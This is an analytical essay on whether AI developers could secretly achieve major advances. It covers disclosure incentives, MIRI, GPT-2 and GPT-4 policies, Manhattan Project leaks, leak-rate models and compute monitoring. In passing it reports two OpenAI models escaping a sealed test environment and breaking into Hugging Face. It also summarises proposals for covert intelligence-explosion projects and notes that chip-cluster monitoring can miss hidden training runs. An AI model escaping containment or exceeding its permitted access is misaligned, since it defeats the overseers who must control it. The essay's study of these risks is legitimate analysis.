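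Five years later, a potential donor complained in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that MIRI had withheld most of its work, and asked for a list of projects and their costs. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that such lists were missing because MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, not because of secrecy. The employee also described a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 that had produced "(essentially) nothing".

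Outsiders can't check these verdicts, because most of the research remains private, and a group with a valuable secret could also claim to have failed. But MIRI told its own donors that the work its leaders had been most excited about had not succeeded, and by 2023 it had made policy and public communication its main activities, which fits that account. The research was also meant to improve understanding of how to build AGI safely, not to build it. If it had succeeded in secret, MIRI would have been hiding that understanding.

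### Peter Voss's estimate and company

Very few people were trying to build AGI in this period. Goertzel quoted an estimate by Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and AI theorist, that 80% of people working in AI didn't believe in general intelligence, and that 80% of the rest considered it impossible or a very long way off. Of those who remained, 80% worked on narrower projects that produced results sooner, and 80% of the others had the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves 16 people in every 10,000, and Voss added that nearly all of them lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. The percentages are clearly rough guesses, and the last one depends on Voss's own view of which framework was right.

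Voss later developed Aigo, a conversational assistant, and released videos of it in use. Many AGI projects offered less, often publishing designs without experimental results. The videos show only what Voss chose to demonstrate, so he could have had a better system in private. But a company that sells an assistant has an obvious reason to put its best technology into it, and no stronger system has come to light.

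### What an outsider could infer from silence

An outsider who knew none of these outcomes could still have roughly estimated how likely a silent project was to be hiding progress. In this invented example, 60% of AGI projects are stalled, 35% are advancing openly and 5% are advancing secretly. The chance of falling silent is 80% for a stalled project, 10% for one advancing openly and 95% for one advancing secretly. The table applies these figures to 2,000 imaginary projects.

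| Type of project | Number | Number that fall silent | Share of all silent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalled** | 1,200 | 960 | 85% |
| **Advancing openly** | 700 | 70 | 6% |
| **Advancing secretly** | 100 | 95 | 8% |

Silence raises the chance of secret progress from 5% to about 8%, so an outsider is right to become a little more suspicious. But it raises the chance that the project is stalled much further, from 60% to about 85%. Silence is mostly evidence against open progress. It does little to distinguish stalled projects from secretly successful ones, because both are usually quiet. Stalled projects outnumber secret successes twelve to one overall, and still by about ten to one among silent projects. For silence alone to raise the chance of secret progress to 50%, the outsider would need to start at 36%, assuming the ratio of stalled projects to openly successful ones stayed the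 same.

Other observations, such as staff losses and changes of direction, are more informative. Suppose that half of the stalled projects lose staff and change direction within a few years, but only one in twenty of the advancing projects do. Among the silent projects, 480 stalled ones and about eight advancing ones would then do both. Only about five of those eight would be advancing secretly, so the chance that a silent project that did both is secretly advancing falls to about 1%. Webmind and MIRI both lost staff and changed direction.

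No known quiet project produced a hidden AGI, though these cases cannot rule out one that was never discovered. The large advances that followed came from well-funded companies whose work on neural networks was public knowledge. Webmind and MIRI had both pursued other approaches. In 2001, Goertzel surveyed the competition and saw no evidence that anyone else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. MIRI spent three years working on an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train the systems that overtook it. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, some MIRI staff found them more impressive than they had expected.

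## Why would a developer say less, or more, than it knows?

A developer can disclose what a system can do, how it works, or the system itself, and it can disclose some of these without the others. OpenAI once explained how a model worked but withheld the model, and later sold a model while keeping its workings secret.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It published samples, test scores and a technical paper, but released only a small version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and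 released a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing, so the policy kept a model of that size out of public hands for about six months.

OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4 in March 2023. It sold access at once and published scores on the bar exam and many other tests, but it left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years.

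The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated the safety argument in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. Closer to advanced AI, he argued, openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could shrink the leader's advantage. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, which a two-week lead wouldn't allow. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably good in both periods. His argument gives developers a public-spirited reason to keep their methods private, but secrecy also protects their profits. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason mattered more unless someone like Sutskever tells them.

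### Reasons to say less

Developers who fear being copied have the most reason to withhold their methods. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, partly because competitors could train on it, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. A test score reveals less, although rivals can learn from it that an approach they had doubted works.

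Fear of misuse is mainly a reason to withhold the system itself. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. A company with this worry can still tell the public what its model can do, as OpenAI did in 2019.

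Developers also fear the public's reaction. In 2017 Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud AI division, urged colleagues in an email to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI when they announced it. Thousands of employees signed a protest against the project, the *New York Times* published the email in 2018, and Google then decided not to renew the contract.

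A developer may keep quiet to avoid government interference, which can damage a project more than critics can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its funding. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 also aimed to avoid government interference, by finishing a seed AI before the subject became a public policy issue.

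Disclosure can also expose a developer to lawsuits, especially over training data. *The Verge* asked Sutskever in 2023 whether OpenAI could state definitively that GPT-4's data contained no pirated material, and he did not reply. He said OpenAI kept the data secret for much the same reason it kept the model's size secret, because both were technology. That may be true, but a company that lists its data also gives copyright holders evidence they could use to sue. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI that December over the use of its articles.

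Finally, a developer may avoid naming a date so that it can't miss one. Webmind promised its thinking machine for mid-2002, and OpenCog's timeline projected human-level AGI by 2021. Anyone could see that both forecasts had failed.

### Reasons to say more

Saying little can make it harder for a developer to raise money. Newspaper coverage brought Webmind some of its investors, and the leading companies now need far more money than Webmind did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed the papers for a public share offering by late October 2026. The filing publicly describes the company's business and risks. US law makes companies liable for serious misstatements in such filings, so the filings are better evidence than interviews.

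Secrecy also makes it harder to hire researchers, who build careers on their publications. Apple kept its AI research private until December 2016, when its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced that the staff could publish. Observers had long blamed the policy for Apple's trouble recruiting. Soares expected the same trouble when MIRI made its research private two years later.

A company has to tell customers about a product to sell it, and may want to do so before the product is ready. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, while still testing it.

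A developer can earn scientific credit while releasing only the result. Mills says that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with a research version of Claude that the public can't use. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Both companies showed that they had very strong models without having to let outsiders use them.

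Some developers talk because they want to warn people or change the law. In July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their request would make little sense unless they said something about how fast their own systems were improving.

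### Lowering and raising expectations

In January 2025 some outsiders thought OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, while others believed reports that progress at the large laboratories had stalled. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced the first belief to hints that OpenAI employees had posted online and to a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argued that reasoning models could produce the training data for better reasoning models. On this theory OpenAI might already have "broken out", and a later model, o4 or o5, would be able to automate the remaining research.

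Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 20 January that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. In the same message, he promised "some very cool stuff" but asked people to "pls chill" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"*, 2025). Noam Brown, who worked on the reasoning models, had complained a few days earlier about vague hype and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

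Altman had helped to create those expectations. In a blog post that month, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. Fortune (2025) also pointed to a six-word story he had posted less than three weeks before: "near the singularity; unclear which side".

Eighteen months later, on 25 July 2026, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to the University of Sydney article, and he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

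The two statements don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal in between. They differ more in how easily an outsider can check them. The January denial named a product and a month, so a release of AGI in February would have proved it false. The denial also made business sense, since customers who expect AGI will be disappointed by a model that is merely better. The July statement named no measurement that could prove it wrong. Branwen's theory was at least premature, as the industry still had not reached full recursive self-improvement in August 2026.

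### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. In a podcast interview late that year, Sutskever declined to say what the company was working on, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Monthly*. He did describe the kind of system he had in mind, which was something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old that would go out and learn a trade. He thought the industry's current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and that human-level AI was perhaps 5 to 20 years away.

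Few of the motives for talking apply to such a company. It has no customers, can brief its investors in private, and can recruit on Sutskever's reputation. He was still willing to speak publicly about policy, and signed the July 2026 letter.

The valuation doesn't show that the company has a hidden result either, because investors may be paying for a person and a long search. Singularity University cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of dozens of research-first start-ups, some worth billions without a product. One investor told the newspaper that he was keen on people who are 22 now and will spend the next decade searching for AGI.

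The table compares what outsiders received in four cases.

| Case | What it can do | How it works | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, February 2019** | Published | Mostly published | A small version only |
| **GPT-4, March 2023** | Published | Withheld | Sold |
| **Research version of Claude, November 2026** | Shown through a proof | Withheld | None |
| **Safe Superintelligence, late 2025** | Withheld | Withheld | None |

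### The economics of disclosure

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the early 1980s. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can report or conceal any fact about a product but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman published a similar model the same year.

Suppose that the quality of firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a firm can prove its quality for free, and that outsiders rate each silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms. If every firm is silent, that rating is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. The average of the remaining firms is then 25, so those above 25 disclose too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the very worst firms have nothing to gain. Milgrom concluded that a buyer should respond to silence with "extreme skepticism", and that the seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

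Robert Verrecchia, building on work by Boyan Jovanovic, showed in 1983 that the argument fails if disclosure is costly. Let *P* be the rating of a silent firm, and suppose that proving its quality costs any firm the equivalent of 10 rating points. A firm of quality *x* then discloses only if *x* − 10 is at least *P*, so firms below *P* + 10 stay silent. Their average quality is (*P* + 10)/2, which must equal their rating, *P*. This gives *P* = 10, so every firm below 20 stays silent. Silence is still a sign of low quality, because stronger firms disclose.

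The cost of proof matters even when the only problem with a firm's information is its age. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models firms that hold exact observations of something that keeps changing but tends to return to its average. Firms with fresh observations pay to prove how recent they are. Two old observations are worth almost the same, so firms with old ones keep quiet rather than pay to prove that theirs are slightly fresher.

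Doubt about whether a firm has any news also breaks the result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. The explanation is that outsiders can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has none. Suppose that half of 100 firms have no evidence of their own quality, which averages 50. Of the other half, those below *P* stay silent, which makes *P*/2 firms with an average quality of *P*/2. The rating of a silent firm is then

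*P* = (50 × 50 + *P*/2 × *P*/2) / (50 + *P*/2),

which gives *P* ≈ 41. About 29% of the silent firms are hiding a poor result. An AI company can exploit the same doubt if it has an embarrassing test result, because a company that never ran the test would also have nothing to report.

In both cases, a firm that withholds news has bad news. A firm would hide a breakthrough only if disclosure were more costly for the strongest firms. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the earlier theories into one model in which the cost of disclosure can vary between firms and depend on their quality. They give reasons to expect this, such as differences in how easily rivals could copy an innovation. The cost can also be negative, since news of a strong lead may deter competitors.

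In an invented example of this kind, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Firms up to 80 lose nothing by disclosing, but firms above 80 lose 60 points because they have something worth copying or regulating. Even a firm of quality 100 would keep only 40 points after disclosing. If a silent firm's rating, *P*, is more than 40, every firm above 80 prefers silence, and so does every firm below *P*.

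For every 100 firms there are then *P* silent ones at the bottom, with an average quality of *P*/2, and 20 at the top, with an average of 90. The rating of a silent firm must equal the average of the two groups together:

*P* = (*P* × *P*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*P* + 20)

Multiplying out gives *P*² + 20*P* = *P*²/2 + 1,800, or *P*² + 40*P* − 3,600 = 0. The positive solution is *P* = √4,000 − 20, or about 43, which is above 40 as required. Firms below 43 and firms above 80 stay silent, while those in between disclose. About 63 firms are silent, and 20 of them are above 80, so a silent firm has about a 32% chance of being among the strongest. Outsiders would also underestimate the frontier, because the best firm that discloses has a quality of 80.

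The same assumptions allow two other outcomes. If outsiders rate silence at zero, even the strongest firms do better by disclosing, despite the cost, so every firm discloses. The other outcome is a rating near 26, which is unstable. If the rating starts slightly lower, more firms disclose and it falls to zero, while if it starts slightly higher, it climbs to 43. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the outcome with the highest rating. In either of the others, silent firms could ask outsiders to rate silence higher, and the firms with a reason to ask would be exactly those that justify the higher rating.

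The 32% depends heavily on the invented numbers. If disclosing takes away 50 points instead of 60, the best firm keeps 50, which is more than the 43 it gets by staying silent. It discloses, the average of the silent firms falls, and the others follow until no firm is silent. If disclosing takes away 90 points, but only from firms above 98, a silent firm is rated 18 and has a 10% chance of being among the strongest. Silence can therefore conceal the leaders only if they would lose a great deal by disclosing, and even then it mostly conceals weak firms.

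The model also assumes that a firm can prove whatever it discloses, but outsiders can't check most of what a developer says about an unreleased model. Firms in the model choose only once whether to disclose everything or nothing, but a real company that has published scores every year and then stops reveals more than one that never published any. The model has a single audience that rewards high quality, while a developer may want investors to think its system is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. Finally, outsiders in the model know how much disclosure costs each kind of firm, which few people outside an AI company could estimate.

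Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts by managers at ordinary companies and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely between firms. Managers also disclosed a good deal of bad news, which a model with the same fixed cost for every firm would not predict.

### Will secrecy become more attractive?

Kokotajlo and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both expect developers to disclose less as AI improves. In Kokotajlo's essay, AGI means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He thought companies were already taking months to announce new capabilities, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to wait longer, even while the system automated their research.

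Kokotajlo expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their progress secret because they would fear a public backlash and general chaos. They would also expect competitors who learned of it to race harder, and might privately worry that someone would shut the project down. Secrecy would become easier too, because a project that uses AIs as researchers needs fewer human ones. However, he expected the leaders to tell the White House, even if their intentions were bad, because a whistleblower could alarm a President who knew nothing about the project, while a President who was already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

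Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous, for much the same reason as Bostrom. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and expects the Chinese government to find out through spying. If he is right, secrecy does little to slow the race and mainly keeps the public and outside scientists from checking the project's decisions. AI Futures presents this view as tentative. The argument depends on how much effort rivals are holding in reserve, which is hard to measure.

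Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, begins with the argument that releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. A company has to build safeguards and interfaces, prepare its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It must also train the model in skills that its own research doesn't need, such as designing slides. The political risk may grow as well, since each release could put another group of office workers out of a job and provoke the government. The same model used internally would attract much less attention.

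A constant release delay leaves the public further behind when progress speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a company that releases each model six months after building it offers the public about 70% of the capability it has. If the measure doubles every three months, the same delay reduces that share to 25%.

Meanwhile the benefits of release fall, because a company can expect to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel supports this with estimates from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power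 goes to training, experiments or that internal use. These are an investor's estimates, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic already uses less of its computing power to serve customers than for its own work.

The motives for talking weaken both forecasts to different degrees. A frontier model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up, so a company that depends on sales loses revenue with every week of delay. A company could try to fund itself with investment alone, as Safe Superintelligence does, but Anthropic and OpenAI have much larger computing bills. The need for sales is therefore a strong reason to keep releasing something, but a weaker reason to release the best model, because a company only has to sell a better one than its competitors do.

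Investors, scientific credit and public policy give developers reasons to reveal what a model can do, but developers can respond to all three without giving the public access. This fits what the leading companies did in late 2026, when they published mathematical results and progress charts that included unreleased models but kept the models to themselves. Patel's forecast concerns access, and the early evidence is consistent with it. Kokotajlo forecasts that a developer will hide the capability itself, which Anthropic and OpenAI are not doing completely. But neither company has announced AGI in his sense, and a developer that reached it would have a much stronger fear of being shut down.

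Patel rejects misuse as an excuse for keeping a model internal. If a company can't trust its monitors to stop a member of the public from building a weapon, he argues, it shouldn't trust them to supervise the same model while it builds its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The comparison is imperfect, because some members of the public will try thousands of ways to defeat a safeguard, and most employees have no reason to. Patel's argument is strong for a model that deceives its users, which is dangerous inside the company as well as outside, but weaker for one that obeys them too readily, since that model may be dangerous only in public.

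### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Critics have long suspected that developers exaggerate danger for publicity. Some researchers accused OpenAI of this in 2019, since describing GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release" also advertised it. A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see this risk in the scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Limits on these models would benefit companies that keep their weights private.

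On open-weight models, Amodei replies that a developer can't withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. He had answered a broader version of the charge in October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules. Amodei said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's AI safety law. That answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but it doesn't show that the company's proposals always put it at some disadvantage. In October 2026 someone leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz, who is generally sympathetic to regulation, thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

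The companies also say that caution can delay their work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to accept such delays, so the delays are better evidence of sincerity than the warnings. Outsiders can't easily check how long the delays were or whether other problems caused them. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* required less sacrifice, because it asked for government support and didn't commit any company to slow down alone.

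Marketing is a poor explanation for what employees told Mills anonymously. Some called for an end to training new models, which would hurt their employers' business, and several thought their executives were out of touch with the risks. The employees may still be wrong about how powerful the models are. But the Riemann proof is public, so mathematicians can check it without trusting anyone's motives.

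## Could a large AI project keep a major advance secret?

Governments have kept very large projects secret from the public for years, though not always from foreign spies. Companies have been worse at keeping secrets, because unhappy employees talk to reporters. An AI company would face both spies and leaks, but if AI systems did most of its research, far fewer people would need to know about an advance.

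### The Manhattan Project

People on both sides of this argument cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plants, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry. Most Americans first heard of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

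In his essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo writes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The claim about Congress needs some qualification. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress voted $800 million for the bomb in an innocuous clause in 1944, and only eight legislators knew what the money was for. But the others could tell that something very large was under way. In a memo, Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost, and over the lack of official explanation. Rumours of waste and expensive housing were going round. A Senate committee on war spending had decided to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, and the War Department had refused. Truman had chaired that committee, but he received a full briefing on the bomb only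 after he became President.

Soviet intelligence learned of British and American talk of a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its organisation to build one, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on detailed plans from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied there at the same time, and none of the three knew about the other two. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Espionage probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Germany and Japan, which had no spies inside the project, heard only rumours.

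Most of the Soviet sources volunteered out of political conviction, not for money. AI companies also employ people with strong convictions about what they are building, including some who fear it could cause human extinction.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project talked more freely with each other than its reputation suggests. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that most people knew only their own task. But at Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss the whole problem. This helped them solve it, but it also let a spy in one division learn what the others were doing.

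Minor leaks from the Manhattan Project were common. From September 1943 its security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, according to an official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most seem to have been accidental. In one case, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The wider public didn't learn what the project was for, partly because American newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code. The official history also credits patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. An AI company in peacetime could rely much less on press censorship or on loyalty of this kind.

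### Dragonfly and Maven

Google kept two controversial projects secret for much shorter periods. In September 2017 it won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Gizmodo reported the contract the following March, after employees had begun arguing about it internally. Google also began developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, in 2017. Only a few hundred of its roughly 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, but The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, using internal documents.

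In both cases, employees objected to the purpose of the work. A research breakthrough might not offend anyone, so employees would have one less reason to expose it, although those who are proud of it may boast about it.

### How likely is a leak?

Suppose that each insider has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of *N* insiders leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

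1 − 0.995^*N*.

That gives about a 14% chance of a leak with 30 insiders and 92% with 500. How long they must keep the secret matters as much as the number of people. The chance of a leak is about 36% if 30 people must stay quiet for three years, and about 47% if 500 must do so for only three months.

Insiders probably don't decide independently whether to leak, because they react to the same events. A decision that disturbs one employee often disturbs hundreds, as Maven did, while good pay or fear of prosecution may keep everyone quiet at once. The Los Alamos spies didn't coordinate, but they shared a political sympathy. Suppose that half of all projects are calm, with a leak rate of 0.1% per insider, and half are disturbing, with a rate of 0.9%. The average rate is still 0.5%. With 500 insiders, the chance of a leak is 39% in a calm project and 99% in a disturbing one. That averages 69%,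 compared with 92% if the rate were 0.5% in every project. With 30 insiders, the average falls only from 14% to 13%. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of a leak mainly for large groups.

Another assumption in the formula is that any leak ends the secret. If the Manhattan Project's 1,500 cases came from about 130,000 people over two years, the rate was about 0.6% per person per year, close to the invented figure. Yet the public learned almost nothing. A leak exposes a project only if it reaches someone who understands it, believes it and can publish it.

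The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure the rate of exposure directly in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes fitted a model to three secrets that had come out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, an FBI scandal over unreliable forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. Even using a rate that favoured the conspirators, with each person having about a four in a million chance of exposing the secret each year, Grimes found that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would probably have come out within four years.

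Critics pointed out that all three secrets had been exposed. A sample like this can't include secrets that were kept, so it makes exposure look more likely than it is. The headcounts cause the opposite error. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of about 30,000, although far fewer people knew about the programme, which made each insider look less likely to leak. The journal also published a correction to the original paper, because a mathematical mistake had let the chance that a secret had already come out fall over time, which is impossible.

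The cases give very different exposure rates even before these corrections. PRISM lasted about six years, which works out to one exposure per 180,000 person-years. The FBI case involved about 500 people over six years, or one exposure per 3,000 person-years. The table applies both rough rates, and the invented one, to a single year.

| Annual chance of exposure per insider | 30 insiders | 500 insiders |
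|---|---|---|
| **1 in 200 (invented)** | 14% | 92% |
| **1 in 3,000 (FBI case)** | 1% | 15% |
| **1 in 180,000 (PRISM)** | 0.02% | 0.3% |

AI companies seem nearer the top row than the bottom one. Anthropic couldn't keep its draft bill private, and many people talked to Mills about unreleased models. Neither example shows how well the companies would guard a secret they treated as seriously as a weapon.

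### If AI systems do the research

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 online essay, argues that past leak rates will stop applying once AI systems do most of the research, because a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The usual argument against secrecy is that an intelligence explosion would take enormous resources, and that the hundreds of employees in this industry who would notice it couldn't keep it secret. The essay agrees about the resources but disputes that hundreds of employees would have to know.

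To explain why AI workers might be more discreet, the essay describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. The researcher can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and suspects that any news about the rest of the project is fake. Measures like these are expensive and make people less productive. They cost much less with AI systems, because a company can record everything a system reads and writes and erase its memory afterwards.

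In the essay, the company would also move many of its remaining human staff to other projects, since a wave of departures would look suspicious. AI systems would monitor internal computers for whistleblowing attempts and identify the employees most likely to make them, so that managers could keep those employees away from sensitive work. AI assistants could also help separated teams stay productive by revealing restricted information only when a task required it.

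In a six-month project, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 30 reduces the chance of a leak from 71% to 7%, if each insider has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking. But the other 470 employees know that the company has moved them off the project. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a reporter that something odd is going on, the total chance that someone talks rises to about 27%. These employees could offer only suspicions, which are easier to deny.

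AI workers may not be as discreet as the essay assumes either. It says they can't leave their workplace, but the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had left theirs. Ten thousand copies of one model also don't act as independent insiders. Their number hardly matters if nothing in the model's training or instructions leads it to contact outsiders, but if some situation does, many copies may do it at once.

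The essay lists other obstacles to secrecy. Training a powerful model might require constant interaction with customers, and Kokotajlo also accepts that this would make secrecy difficult. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about a covert project, so governments would have less reason to want one. The company would also need perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, on the essay's very rough estimate. The essay notes that private investors have paid for projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel at $21 billion in today's money and an Australian gas project at $54 billion, but those investors knew what they were buying. An AI company could raise the money by selling weaker models or by giving a few trading firms limited access to a strong one.

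People might not believe an employee who spoke out. According to the essay, if a post announced that the explosion had begun, people would dismiss it as more AI hype. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or logs of the model doing research by itself. A company that records everything its AI workers do would have such logs, but an insider would still have to get them out. Another commenter suggested that a company could stage false leaks until nobody listened to real ones.

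A more sceptical commenter thought that the evidence so far was against secrecy, but that this could change quickly. They expected strong competition, and noted that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, outsiders would at least know which ones to watch. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". That seems reasonable as long as people do much of the work and the small team is still only a forecast.

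### What can outsiders infer without a leak?

One clue to the Manhattan Project was a sudden scarcity of British and American papers on nuclear fission. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed it and wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942, as OSTI recounts. He could notice the change because physicists had previously published freely. The leading AI companies already keep most of their methods private, so a similar change would be harder to see. It would be easier to notice if they stopped publishing test scores.

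Hiring is becoming a weaker clue for a related reason. A company that stops recruiting may have automated its research or run short of money. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a company could explain even mass dismissals as an attempt to raise the average quality of its staff.

Data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph them, and chip orders and power connections leave records with other companies. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a developer has, but they can't tell from it what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to run automated AI researchers. Most of the construction might also be finished before an intelligence explosion began.

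A rough calculation shows how little of a large site one training run might need. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, Nvidia chips that have been common in data centres since 2023. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 25,000 of them take

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 35 megawatts. That is 3.5% of the power of a one-gigawatt site, so an observer who knew the site's total consumption to within 5% could miss the entire run.

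Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's summary of the explanation, algorithms had improved so quickly that total training compute had become a poor guide to capability. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even without limiting the speed of its research.

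Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, immediately revised an estimate in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and now thought 25,000 more likely. Part of the reasoning worked backwards from the profit Anthropic makes when it runs the models for customers. An unreleased model has no customers or price, so an outsider would have even less evidence. Nesov also noted that the statement covers most but not all of the year's models, and suspected that the largest had used more.

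The disclosure makes it harder for outsiders to rule out a secret frontier model based on a project's computing power. An analyst who believes that a frontier model needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations would conclude that a project capable of only 10²⁶ can't have one. If 10²⁶ is enough, that conclusion no longer follows, and many smaller projects could secretly have a frontier model. backslashN called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers of one such agreement had assumed.

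Total computing power still helps indicate who can do the research. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A small hidden project could train a strong model if it already knew the best methods, but it would have more trouble inventing them.

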